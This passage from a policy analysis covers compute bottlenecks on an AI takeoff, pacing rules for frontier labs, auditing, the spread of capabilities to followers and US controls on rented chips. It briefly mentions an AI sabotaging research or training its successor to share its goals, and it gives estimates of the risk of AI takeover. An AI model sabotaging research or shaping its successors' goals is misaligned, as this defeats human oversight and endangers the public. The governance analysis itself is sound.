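Davidson replies that factories are a poor guide. Economists have estimated ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while a takeoff could multiply research labour by thousands. Their estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the table shows a thousandfold increase in labour speeding up progress between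 10-fold and 32-fold, so a shortage of chips would not stop takeoff early on, though it might later.

The two sides disagree most about what counts as an experiment. Davidson points out that more efficient algorithms let a fixed number of chips run more experiments. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that these must grow as the largest runs do. Davidson responds that the number of experiments of that size the world can run has been falling for ten years without any slowdown in algorithmic progress. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and the supply of compute grows 3.3-fold, that number falls by a third every year.

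Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. That would be a little over four years of progress at recent rates. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten.

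Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine whether compute can replace researchers. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies respond by using a lot more compute per researcher, one can probably replace the other. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity is above 1 if compute and labour replace each other easily and below 1 if each limits the other.

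Their first model, which counts raw compute, gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes a software-driven takeoff look possible. The second counts how many frontier-size experiments a company could run and gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without adding experiments. So the same 27 observations support either Davidson or Epoch AI depending on what counts as an experiment, which is what the two disagree about.

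The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year, based on a single press report about OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about nine times as much for research as for training that same year. An error in the ratio does no harm if the ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if it changed. Both have since worked with Cunningham and colleagues, who call the results inconclusive.

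Another reason a halt to new chips might slow progress more than Davidson expects is that some algorithms pay off only with a lot of compute. Earlier work estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested key innovations on small models and could account for less than a hundredfold gain at that scale, even after adding others from the literature. Much of the remainder came from such compute-dependent algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* accepts that performance would have improved far less if developers had not kept adding compute. This weakens Davidson's point about the past ten years, since larger training runs may have produced much of what looked like algorithmic progress.

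Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in which capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose both are 10, so capability is 100. Raising A to 100 changes nothing, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling T to 20 as well raises capability to 400. Under this formula, progress would eventually stop if training compute were fixed. But developers may have found algorithms that need a lot of compute because they had a lot of it. With a fixed supply, they would have more reason to look for methods that work on a small scale, as university researchers already do.

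Training runs could still grow after a halt to new chips. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform about 6 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, twelve times as many as it took to train Grok 4, the largest training run with a public compute estimate. That leaves some room for gains even from algorithms that need larger training runs.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether progress could already keep accelerating without more chips or people. Multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to keep accelerating, those points must increase research effort by at least the same factor, or about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI over about that period. That is 9 percent per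 point, which is below the threshold. The engineers probably overestimated their gain, but the gain per point also seems to be rising, and Cunningham and colleagues published before METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled.

This dispute matters less for a compute rule than the length of the takeoff does, because halting new chips does little in a fast takeoff whichever side is right.

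Suppose the pace of takeoff is a function of its progress so far, multiplied by the leader's compute raised to a power p. If experiments never run short, p is 0 and the halt has no effect. With p = 0.5, the pace grows with the square root of compute, as in Cotra's model, and with p = 1 it is proportional to compute. A takeoff that would have lasted T years if compute grew g-fold a year lasts (g^(pT) − 1)/(p ln g) years if compute is frozen.

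| Length of takeoff without a halt | Length with a halt, p = 0.5 | Length with a halt, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.2 months | 3.5 months |
| 18 months | 29 months | 50 months |
| 36 months | 8 years | 29 years |

Halting chip sales adds at most about two weeks to a 3-month takeoff, but 11 to 32 months to an 18-month one if experiments limit progress at all. The bottom row probably overstates the delay, because over so many years developers would find ways to use less compute, and the leader could rent chips from others. A severe shortage of experiments might also rule out a 3-month takeoff, but halting chip sales would do almost nothing to slow one already under way.

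### Who holds the installed chips

In a fast takeoff, the companies that matter are therefore those that have large clusters when it begins. Epoch AI's estimates for the five frontier developers with the most compute show that there are few such companies.

| Developer | Compute used in December 2025, in H100 equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
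| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million chips, or 38 percent of the 16 million that were probably in operation. The order may well have changed since. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and outside forecasters expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of the year. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

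Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, about three quarters of it on chips Google designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave.

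Google and Meta are on both lists, so a rule that covered all the main users and owners would apply to eight companies. Including the owners gives a regulator a second way to reach the same chips. If OpenAI refused to obey a limit, the government could order the companies that own the chips it uses to switch them off. Including owners also helps a regulator track chips that change hands. The Colossus 1 deal alone moved about a quarter as much compute to Anthropic as the company was using at the end of 2025.

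The rule should count all of Google's and Meta's chips. Google had perhaps 4 million H100 equivalents in operation. DeepMind used about 40% of them, and the rest served cloud customers, recommendation systems and other products. Meta owned about 2.3 million and used many of them to select ads and posts for its users. Either company could move some of those chips to frontier AI during a takeoff, though cloud contracts would make this harder for Google.

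Some large holders may not be on any list. Epoch AI cannot identify the owners of a significant minority of the world's compute. One percent of the operating stock is 160,000 H100 equivalents, more than the roughly 100,000 that OpenAI used at the end of 2023. China has a tenth of the world's compute. If its government pooled all of it, the pool would be about 1.6 million H100 equivalents, close to OpenAI's total. That pool would matter even in a three-month takeoff if China stole a leading model at the start.

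In a slow takeoff, the current list of chip holders soon stops being useful. If the stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, today's chips will supply 17 percent of the world's compute in 18 months and less than 3 percent in three years. Most compute would then belong to the buyers of chips that have not yet been made. Sales controls, which do little in three months, would determine who those buyers are.

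## Limiting how a few companies use their compute

In a fast takeoff, a few companies already hold the compute that matters, and stopping chip sales hardly slows them. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 therefore let these companies keep their chips but limit how they use them. Such rules might cover only three firms, but regulators would need to know far more about each firm than under a FLOP threshold.

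Public debate about this kind of pacing is often vague. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means" or how a government would carry it out. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives one of the more specific answers. It describes four options and suggests starting with the simplest.

### Four options for slowing the leaders

The simplest option is a pause, in which the government would order each company to use its compute only for serving customers, not for training or experiments. Companies would keep earning money, and any chips their customers did not need would sit idle. The AI Futures Project sees a pause as a stopgap, partly because engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

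If a company had to use at least 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, it could still use up to 5 percent for capability research. It would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy data generated by other AI systems, because otherwise its work for customers could feed back into its research.

Research done with the safety share has to be public because regulators would find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research. Much research is both, and the company understands it better than any inspector. If a company has to publish its code and results, using the safety share to improve its models means spending its own compute on work its rivals can use. But a company that has to publish everything may keep its newest methods out of its safety experiments, which would make the experiments less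 useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start the share at around 5 percent, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the share to 25 percent once the arrangement worked.

A limit on research models would bar companies from using any model for AI research until about nine months after its training ended. They could still train and sell newer models, so the public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it. The rule would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether that counted as AI research.

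The most ambitious option is a risk ceiling. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's upcoming work would cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would require that chance to stay below a limit such as 1 percent a month. The AI Futures Project considers this the ideal rule if regulators can run it well. A company with strong evidence of safety could move faster, and every company would have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were less efficient.

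In the project's example, an 18-month takeoff at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and a good system of assessments lowers this to about 40 percent. The ceiling of 1 percent per company per month follows from that target, because three companies that each run this risk for 18 months create a combined risk of 42 percent. This is an enormous risk to permit. The project notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

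A monthly ceiling also permits more total risk the longer takeoff lasts. With three companies at the ceiling throughout, the total is 9 percent over three months and 84 percent over five years. Over 18 months, it rises from 42 percent with three companies to 66 percent with six. A regulator who expects a slow takeoff with many developers would therefore need a much stricter ceiling for each company.

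### How much time each rule would buy

Gan's model of pacing makes it possible to compare the first three options. It assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months, that the pace of capability research grows with the square root of the compute devoted to it, and that AI at the end of takeoff makes this research ten times as fast as AI at the start. Without a rule, a company spends half its compute on capability research. If a rule cuts that share to x, a takeoff of T months stretches to T′ months:

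2^(T′/12) − 1 = √(0.5/x) × (2^(T/12) − 1)

For an 18-month takeoff and a share of 5 percent, the square root is 3.16 and the last bracket is 1.83. Their product is 5.78, which makes T′ about 33 months. The table uses the same assumptions for all three rules, and each rule starts when takeoff does.

| Length of takeoff without a rule | With a 12-month pause at the start | With 5 percent for capability research | With a nine-month limit on research models |
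|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| 18 months | 23 months | 33 months | 26 months |
| 60 months | 61 months | 80 months | 67 months |

The limit on research models adds seven or eight months in every row, so it more than triples the shortest takeoff but lengthens the longest by only about an eighth. If takeoff would otherwise last three months, researchers limited to nine-month-old models would get no help from the new AI until month nine. Most of the progress by then would have come from older tools and more chips. In a five-year takeoff, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one for most of the period. The AI Futures Project therefore hopes that people who doubt a fast takeoff will accept this rule, since they should expect it to be only a small burden.

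Cutting the share of compute adds 5 months to the shortest takeoff and 20 to the longest. These estimates may be too high, because the AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. With the resulting effective share of 10 percent, the three takeoffs last 6, 28 and 74 months.

A company can keep receiving chips during a pause. If its stock doubles every six months, it has four times as many chips after a year. The three-month takeoff takes only about seven weeks once it resumes. In the five-year case, a year's pause delays the end of takeoff by only about two weeks, though chip factories could hardly sustain that doubling rate for so long. A government that ordered a pause would therefore need another limit ready for when it ended.

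A cap on research compute adds most of its delay early in a takeoff, when AI is less capable, while a limit on research models slows the later stages more. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last 3 months of an 18-month takeoff, which favours the limit on research models. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) still narrowly prefer the compute cap because it works immediately. Ideally they would combine the two, but they would support either one alone if it were much easier to pass.

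If a rule stretches a three-month takeoff to eight or ten months, followers that the rule doesn't cover have time to enter the takeoff too, which limits how long the leaders can go slowly.

### Measuring what the chips are doing

To enforce a limit on compute shares, regulators need to know how a company uses its chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a four-step system of verified disclosures.

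1. The company logs every job on its chips. Each entry records how many chip-hours the job took, the type of chip, and who ran it. For research jobs the log also identifies the code and data, along with any AI agent that started the job.
2. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs. Work counts as capability research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. The company converts different chips to a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and estimates how many were idle.
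3. The company publishes the share of compute that went to each use, perhaps every two weeks. It adds its methods, its likely error, and descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as something other than capability research.
4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires of large developers. They would then move the disclosures as soon as possible to documents that carry real penalties for false statements, such as financial filings.

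Their example shows what a company might report before and after a limit on capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers, so the company could earn more in the short run. OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. A company with that many would cut the number used for capability research from about 1.1 million to 330,000, which is still more than three times as many as OpenAI used for everything at the end of 2023.

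A limit set as a share of a company's compute also weakens as the company grows. If its total compute doubles every six months, then after about ten and a half months 19 percent of the total is as much compute as 64 percent was at the start. This makes little difference in a three-month takeoff, but in a slow one the regulator would have to keep lowering the share or set a fixed amount. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a fixed limit, such as 10 percent of what companies spend on compute at the end of 2026.

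In a blog post with the same name as their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. That is plausible for a medium-length takeoff. In Gan's model, a cut from 64 to 15 percent would add nine months to an 18-month takeoff, and a cap that began before takeoff would also postpone its start. The same cut would add less than three months to a three-month takeoff. Larsen and Dean think even a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

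Dean and Larsen consider the basic audit too weak for a real slowdown but expect additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, the error matters more under a strict cap than a loose one. A company that reported using 5 percent for capability research might be using 11 percent, and an 18-month takeoff would then last 28 months instead of 33. A company that reported 19 percent might be using 25 percent, which would make much less difference.

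Dean and Larsen also consider how to confine pacing to frontier companies. A practical reason to do so is that each company covered has to build a logging system, classify huge numbers of jobs and open its records to an auditor. Three companies reporting every two weeks would produce 78 disclosures a year, which a small team of auditors could examine closely. The rule would have to cover all the chips a company rents as well as those it owns, because counting only the data centres it owns would miss most of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

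### Whether companies could stay under a risk ceiling

Under a risk ceiling, the length of the delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, because the ceiling does not specify how much research a company may do. Nobody knows how productive safety research is. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* investigates what a regulator can promise without knowing this.

The regulator in Gan's model promises that risk will never exceed the ceiling and that no stage of AI development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake. In the main scenario, the ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the final AI would pose about 57 times the risk the ceiling allows. Reducing the risk enough would take 5.8 halvings. Each halving takes 2.9 months if safety research is as productive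 as the scenario assumes and gets all the compute, so the company needs at least 17.2 months.

An 18-month takeoff with 12 months of permitted delay leaves 30 months for safety research, which is enough. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, 30 months is too short, and no rule can both allow enough time for the research and keep the delay within 12 months.

Unlike the limit on research models, a risk ceiling suits a slow takeoff better than a fast one. If takeoff would take three months at full speed, the company has only 15 months including the permitted delay, and it cannot meet the ceiling even at the assumed productivity. If takeoff would take five years, the company has 72 months and could meet the ceiling even if safety research were only about a quarter as productive as assumed. These figures assume the final danger is the same in both cases. If the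 three-month takeoff were instead just as dangerous overall, it would concentrate the danger in fewer months and make the ceiling even harder to meet.

Gan also describes a schedule that comes close to the best any rule could do. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research. It then develops AI along the path it would have followed anyway, a year late. By then the company has four times its original compute. Capability research starts with half the original amount, which is one eighth of the new total, and safety research gets the rest.

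This schedule fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. The schedule would be hard on customers, who would get no service until takeoff ended in month 30. If safety research is as productive as assumed, a schedule with 7.5 months of it at the start would also work, and customers would lose only about 4 percent of the value they would otherwise receive over five years.

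Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), argues that companies can do more safety research without cutting capability research. If they take the compute from customers instead, new AI arrives on the same dates, so rivals gain no time. For a fixed limit on what customers lose, this lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent if most of the safety research comes early. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point. The result depends on that limit, and a 51 percent risk is still high, but it suggests that a minimum safety share could be worth having even if a government refused to slow its companies down.

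These numbers are all illustrations based on the AI Futures Project's guesses. Westover doubts that anyone could run a ceiling or a similar system of safety assessments today, because nobody knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on loose judgments under heavy pressure to approve, and companies might carry on as before with an official endorsement. Westover prefers a simple stopgap, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research, while researchers develop better ways to assess risk.

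### What Anthropic has done on its own

Anthropic has tried mild versions of some of these rules. Its chief executive called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, rejects a full pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that careful companies can build it safely. It proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company, and limit how fast AI can improve AI.

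The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though this is probably a slight underestimate. The delay is short because only one training run stops. Researchers can keep running experiments and improving algorithms, and the run benefits from their findings when it starts.

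Anthropic's other measure is a small limit on using new models for research. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it to research how to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and to let an agency extend it. Lifland estimates how much such waits would delay two milestones if companies kept to them throughout takeoff.

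| Wait before using a new model for research | Delay to the Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to the end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model separately and got similar results, with a 14-day wait delaying superintelligence by 37 days. The delays exceed the waits because each AI model starts helping with research later, so its successor arrives later and then has to wait as well. The delays are still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In Gan's model, a nine-month limit delayed takeoff by less than nine months, probably because AI speeds up research less there. The figures in the earlier table may therefore be too low.

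Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. If takeoff needs six more generations of Claude, as Häggström supposes, the waits would delay it by at most 12 weeks in total. But Lifland calls the commitment non-negligible and good practice for longer waits. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capability work to safety, which could slow it more than the training delay does.

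Anthropic has slowed down, and so has OpenAI, which disclosed that it paused training its most capable models in September, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. But either company can reverse its decision at any time, and neither decision binds a competitor. Amodei disagrees with the AI Futures Project about what a law should limit. Rather than cap compute, he would block models that become too capable without matching safeguards, because that approach rewards companies for making models safer.

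### Objections to putting auditors inside companies

Most of these rules depend on embedded auditors, who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has begun working with such auditors. Parekh compares them to bank examiners, who have long worked on site at the firms they supervise.

The arrangement creates a security risk because auditors who move between the three leading companies could learn the secrets of all of them, and a leak might give a trailing competitor months of progress. A leak would be most harmful in a fast takeoff, when a few months of progress could determine who takes part. But a government supervising only three companies could thoroughly vet a few dozen auditors, which would be much harder if it had to supervise fifty companies.

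Auditors may also see what customers type. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, the logs include transcripts of conversations unless the company has agreed with the customer not to retain them. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems for part of the auditing, since a company can erase an AI auditor's memory after each inspection.

A rule that covers so few firms also risks favouritism. A government that disliked one company could press assessors to exaggerate that company's risks, and outsiders would struggle to prove it with only two other companies for comparison. The AI Futures Project accepts that risk ceilings have this weakness. Compute shares are less vulnerable because every company faces the same percentage, and a false figure is easier to expose than a biased judgment. Companies can also put pressure on assessors, and have a strong incentive to persuade them that their AI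 is safe.

Finally, it is unclear who has the authority to impose these rules. The AI Futures Project believes the American government could require pacing today with little preparation, though it acknowledges some versions may need approval from Congress. A reader commenting on its post objects that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or limits on capability, and that legislation takes too long for the timelines under discussion.

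IFP proposes that the government decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too risky. Companies would shift compute and staff to other work, such as new applications, only if they crossed those thresholds, so the rule wouldn't slow AI down if the danger never appeared. Westover objects to waiting because a company that slows down now is easier to believe than one that promises to do so later, and because a late slowdown may leave too little time to reach an international agreement. In a three-month takeoff, regulators could easily spend the first month or two establishing that a company had crossed a threshold, so a conditional rule would need to take effect automatically, based on measurements that auditors inside the company were already making.

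## Reaching followers, open-weight developers and rented compute

A cap on how three leading companies use their compute does not restrict the developers who trail them. In a slow takeoff, those developers have time to train comparable models more cheaply, download a model that someone else has published, or rent chips abroad. A rule that blocks one of these options usually leaves the others available.

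### Why capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given capability costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a developer with a fixed budget can train a better model each year. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) had described the same two effects for improved data efficiency.

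Training gets cheaper because chips perform more operations per dollar and because better algorithms need fewer operations. If i dollars buy f_h(i) operations, and b operations produce a model with performance f_a(b), then performance is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

When either function improves, a developer can get better performance on the same budget or the same performance on a smaller one. The leader and its followers therefore benefit from the same progress in different ways.

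Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that the cost of reaching any given capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost $10 million in about 3.3 years (log 100 / log 4).

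| Budget for one training run | When it buys today's $1 billion capability | What the leader's $1 billion buys by then, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Now | $1 billion of training |
| $100 million | In 1.7 years | $10 billion |
| $10 million | In 3.3 years | $100 billion |
| $1 million | In 5 years | $1 trillion |

The small developer in the third row stays 3.3 years behind if neither budget changes. But leaders have raised their spending much faster than others. If the leader doubled its budget every year while the small developer stayed at $10 million, the lag would grow by six months each year.

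Over a three-month takeoff, the cost of matching the leader's first model would fall only from $1 billion to about $710 million, so almost no additional developers could afford to do it. Over 18 months the cost would fall to $125 million, and over five years to $1 million. By then, a rule that covered every developer able to afford such a model would apply to thousands of companies and universities.

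The fourfold rate is from March 2024 and could be too high or too low. If chips stopped improving and algorithms kept getting better at the rate CNAS gives, the cost would take about 4.7 years to fall from $1 billion to $10 million. At MIRI's much higher estimate of algorithmic progress among developers who are catching up, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, it would take 13 to 20 months.

AI that automates research could also make costs fall faster. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) calls this a slipstream effect, because progress at the frontier would reduce the compute that everyone else needs. But followers benefit only once they learn the new methods. Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers increasingly keep their methods secret, so the methods spread through leaks, independent discovery and researchers who change jobs. In a fast takeoff, the leader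 would probably get more capability from its own compute for months before the new methods reduced the compute that others need.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that supervising the largest spenders addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", because dangerous capabilities will usually appear in their models first. Similarly, if a pause among the leaders lasts long enough for smaller developers to afford the models that the leaders have agreed not to build, those developers have to join too.

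### Why publishing a model is a separate problem

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody else has to train it, so falling training costs no longer matter. Pilz and colleagues call the spread of a published model immediate and irreversible. A user still needs chips to run the model, but a few dozen may be enough for one copy. Renting an Nvidia B300 chip cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, 32 chips would cost about $5,500 a day, or $2 million a year, even if the model had cost $1 billion to train.

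A rule on training can require the developer to test a model before publishing it, but after publication the rule no longer limits who has the capability. The people running copies haven't trained anything, so they are not frontier developers under a law like SB 53. A government could require cloud companies to watch for misuse of published models, but a user who owns a few dozen chips would not need a cloud company.

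If open-weight models kept the lag of six or seven months that Mantell and Stewart measured in cybersecurity in October, then by the end of an 18-month takeoff anyone could download AI as good as the leader had in month 11 or 12. By the end of a five-year takeoff, they could download AI as good as the leader had in month 53 or 54. In a three-month takeoff, nobody could download AI as good as what the leader built during the takeoff until after it ended.

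Open-weight developers are few enough for a regulator to supervise, but many of the best are outside American jurisdiction. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) names two Chinese models, Z.AI's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, as the latest in a run of striking open-weight releases. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that K3's release led to a debate in Silicon Valley about banning such models. A ban could keep American companies from building products on them, but it would not stop Moonshot from publishing and would do little to stop criminals from using copies they had already downloaded.

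CNAS recommends combining compute rules with export controls on certain trained models, but in November 2026 the United States removed its export-control category for model parameters, which it had created in January 2025 and never enforced. Such controls might have helped keep closed American models from spreading, but could not have recalled a model that was already public.

There are good reasons to allow open-weight models. Independent researchers can study them without the developer's permission, and users can run small ones on their own devices without sending private data to a company. Pilz and colleagues suggest giving the parameters of dangerous models only to responsible researchers, which would allow some independent study but stop other users from running those models privately. The case for restricting publication is strongest for capabilities that would do serious harm before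 anyone could build defences, and much weaker for a model that merely took a lot of compute to train.

### How the United States restricted rented compute

American export controls show how closing one route brings more parties under a rule. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover cloud computing.

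This mattered more as Chinese developers improved. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. He also said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

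BIS closed most of the rental route with a rule that took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

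Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, and about 760 H100s reach the threshold. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) says in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that this threshold covers almost any AI data centre.

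At 40 percent of their rated speed, 760 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese company could not avoid the limit by spreading a large training run over several connected sites, because the rule adds up the compute of data centres that work together as one. The company might still rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites and use them for experiments, which don't all have to run in the same place.

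The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS considers them likely places for diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must file reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these reports are monthly. Each measure brought new parties under the controls.

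| Date | Route that BIS restricted | Who came under the controls |
|---|---|---|
| From October 2022 | Buying chips for use in China | Chipmakers and exporters selling to China |
| November 2023 | Buying chips through subsidiaries abroad | Anyone selling to a Chinese company's subsidiary, in any country |
| November 2026 | Renting chips abroad | Data centres worldwide that serve Chinese companies, and their suppliers |
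| November 2026 | Diverting chips through other countries | Exporters to five more countries, and buyers there |
| November 2026 | Having foreign factories make advanced chips | More of the chip factories and packaging companies that serve outside designers |

BIS had to restate the second of these measures in May 2026 because companies were unsure whether it still applied, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

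The 2026 rule also applies to chips after they are sold. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the threshold, the change of use needs a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale or the chips are inside a foreign-made server. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the requirement that data centres, chip factories and exporters "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including indirect owners. A rule aimed at a handful of Chinese developers therefore requires customer checks by thousands of companies that have never trained a model.

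This kind of rule can act faster than a ban on sales because it affects chips that are already running. BIS also skipped the usual advance notice, so the rule took effect three days after BIS filed it. But data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If a three-month takeoff had begun on the day the rule took effect, those companies could have kept using the chips for nearly all of it.

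Some of the compute that Chinese companies lose may go to the leaders. In *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026), the head of a firm that tracks rental prices says Asian data centres are trying to find US renters for their capacity. The rental price of a B300 had fallen 7 percent since the end of October. A government that wanted to slow both leaders and followers would also need to limit its own companies. Otherwise, the rule for followers would make the leaders' research slightly cheaper.

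### The expected effect on Moonshot and Z.AI

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company told Reuters (carried by The Business Times) that Moonshot expects this gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

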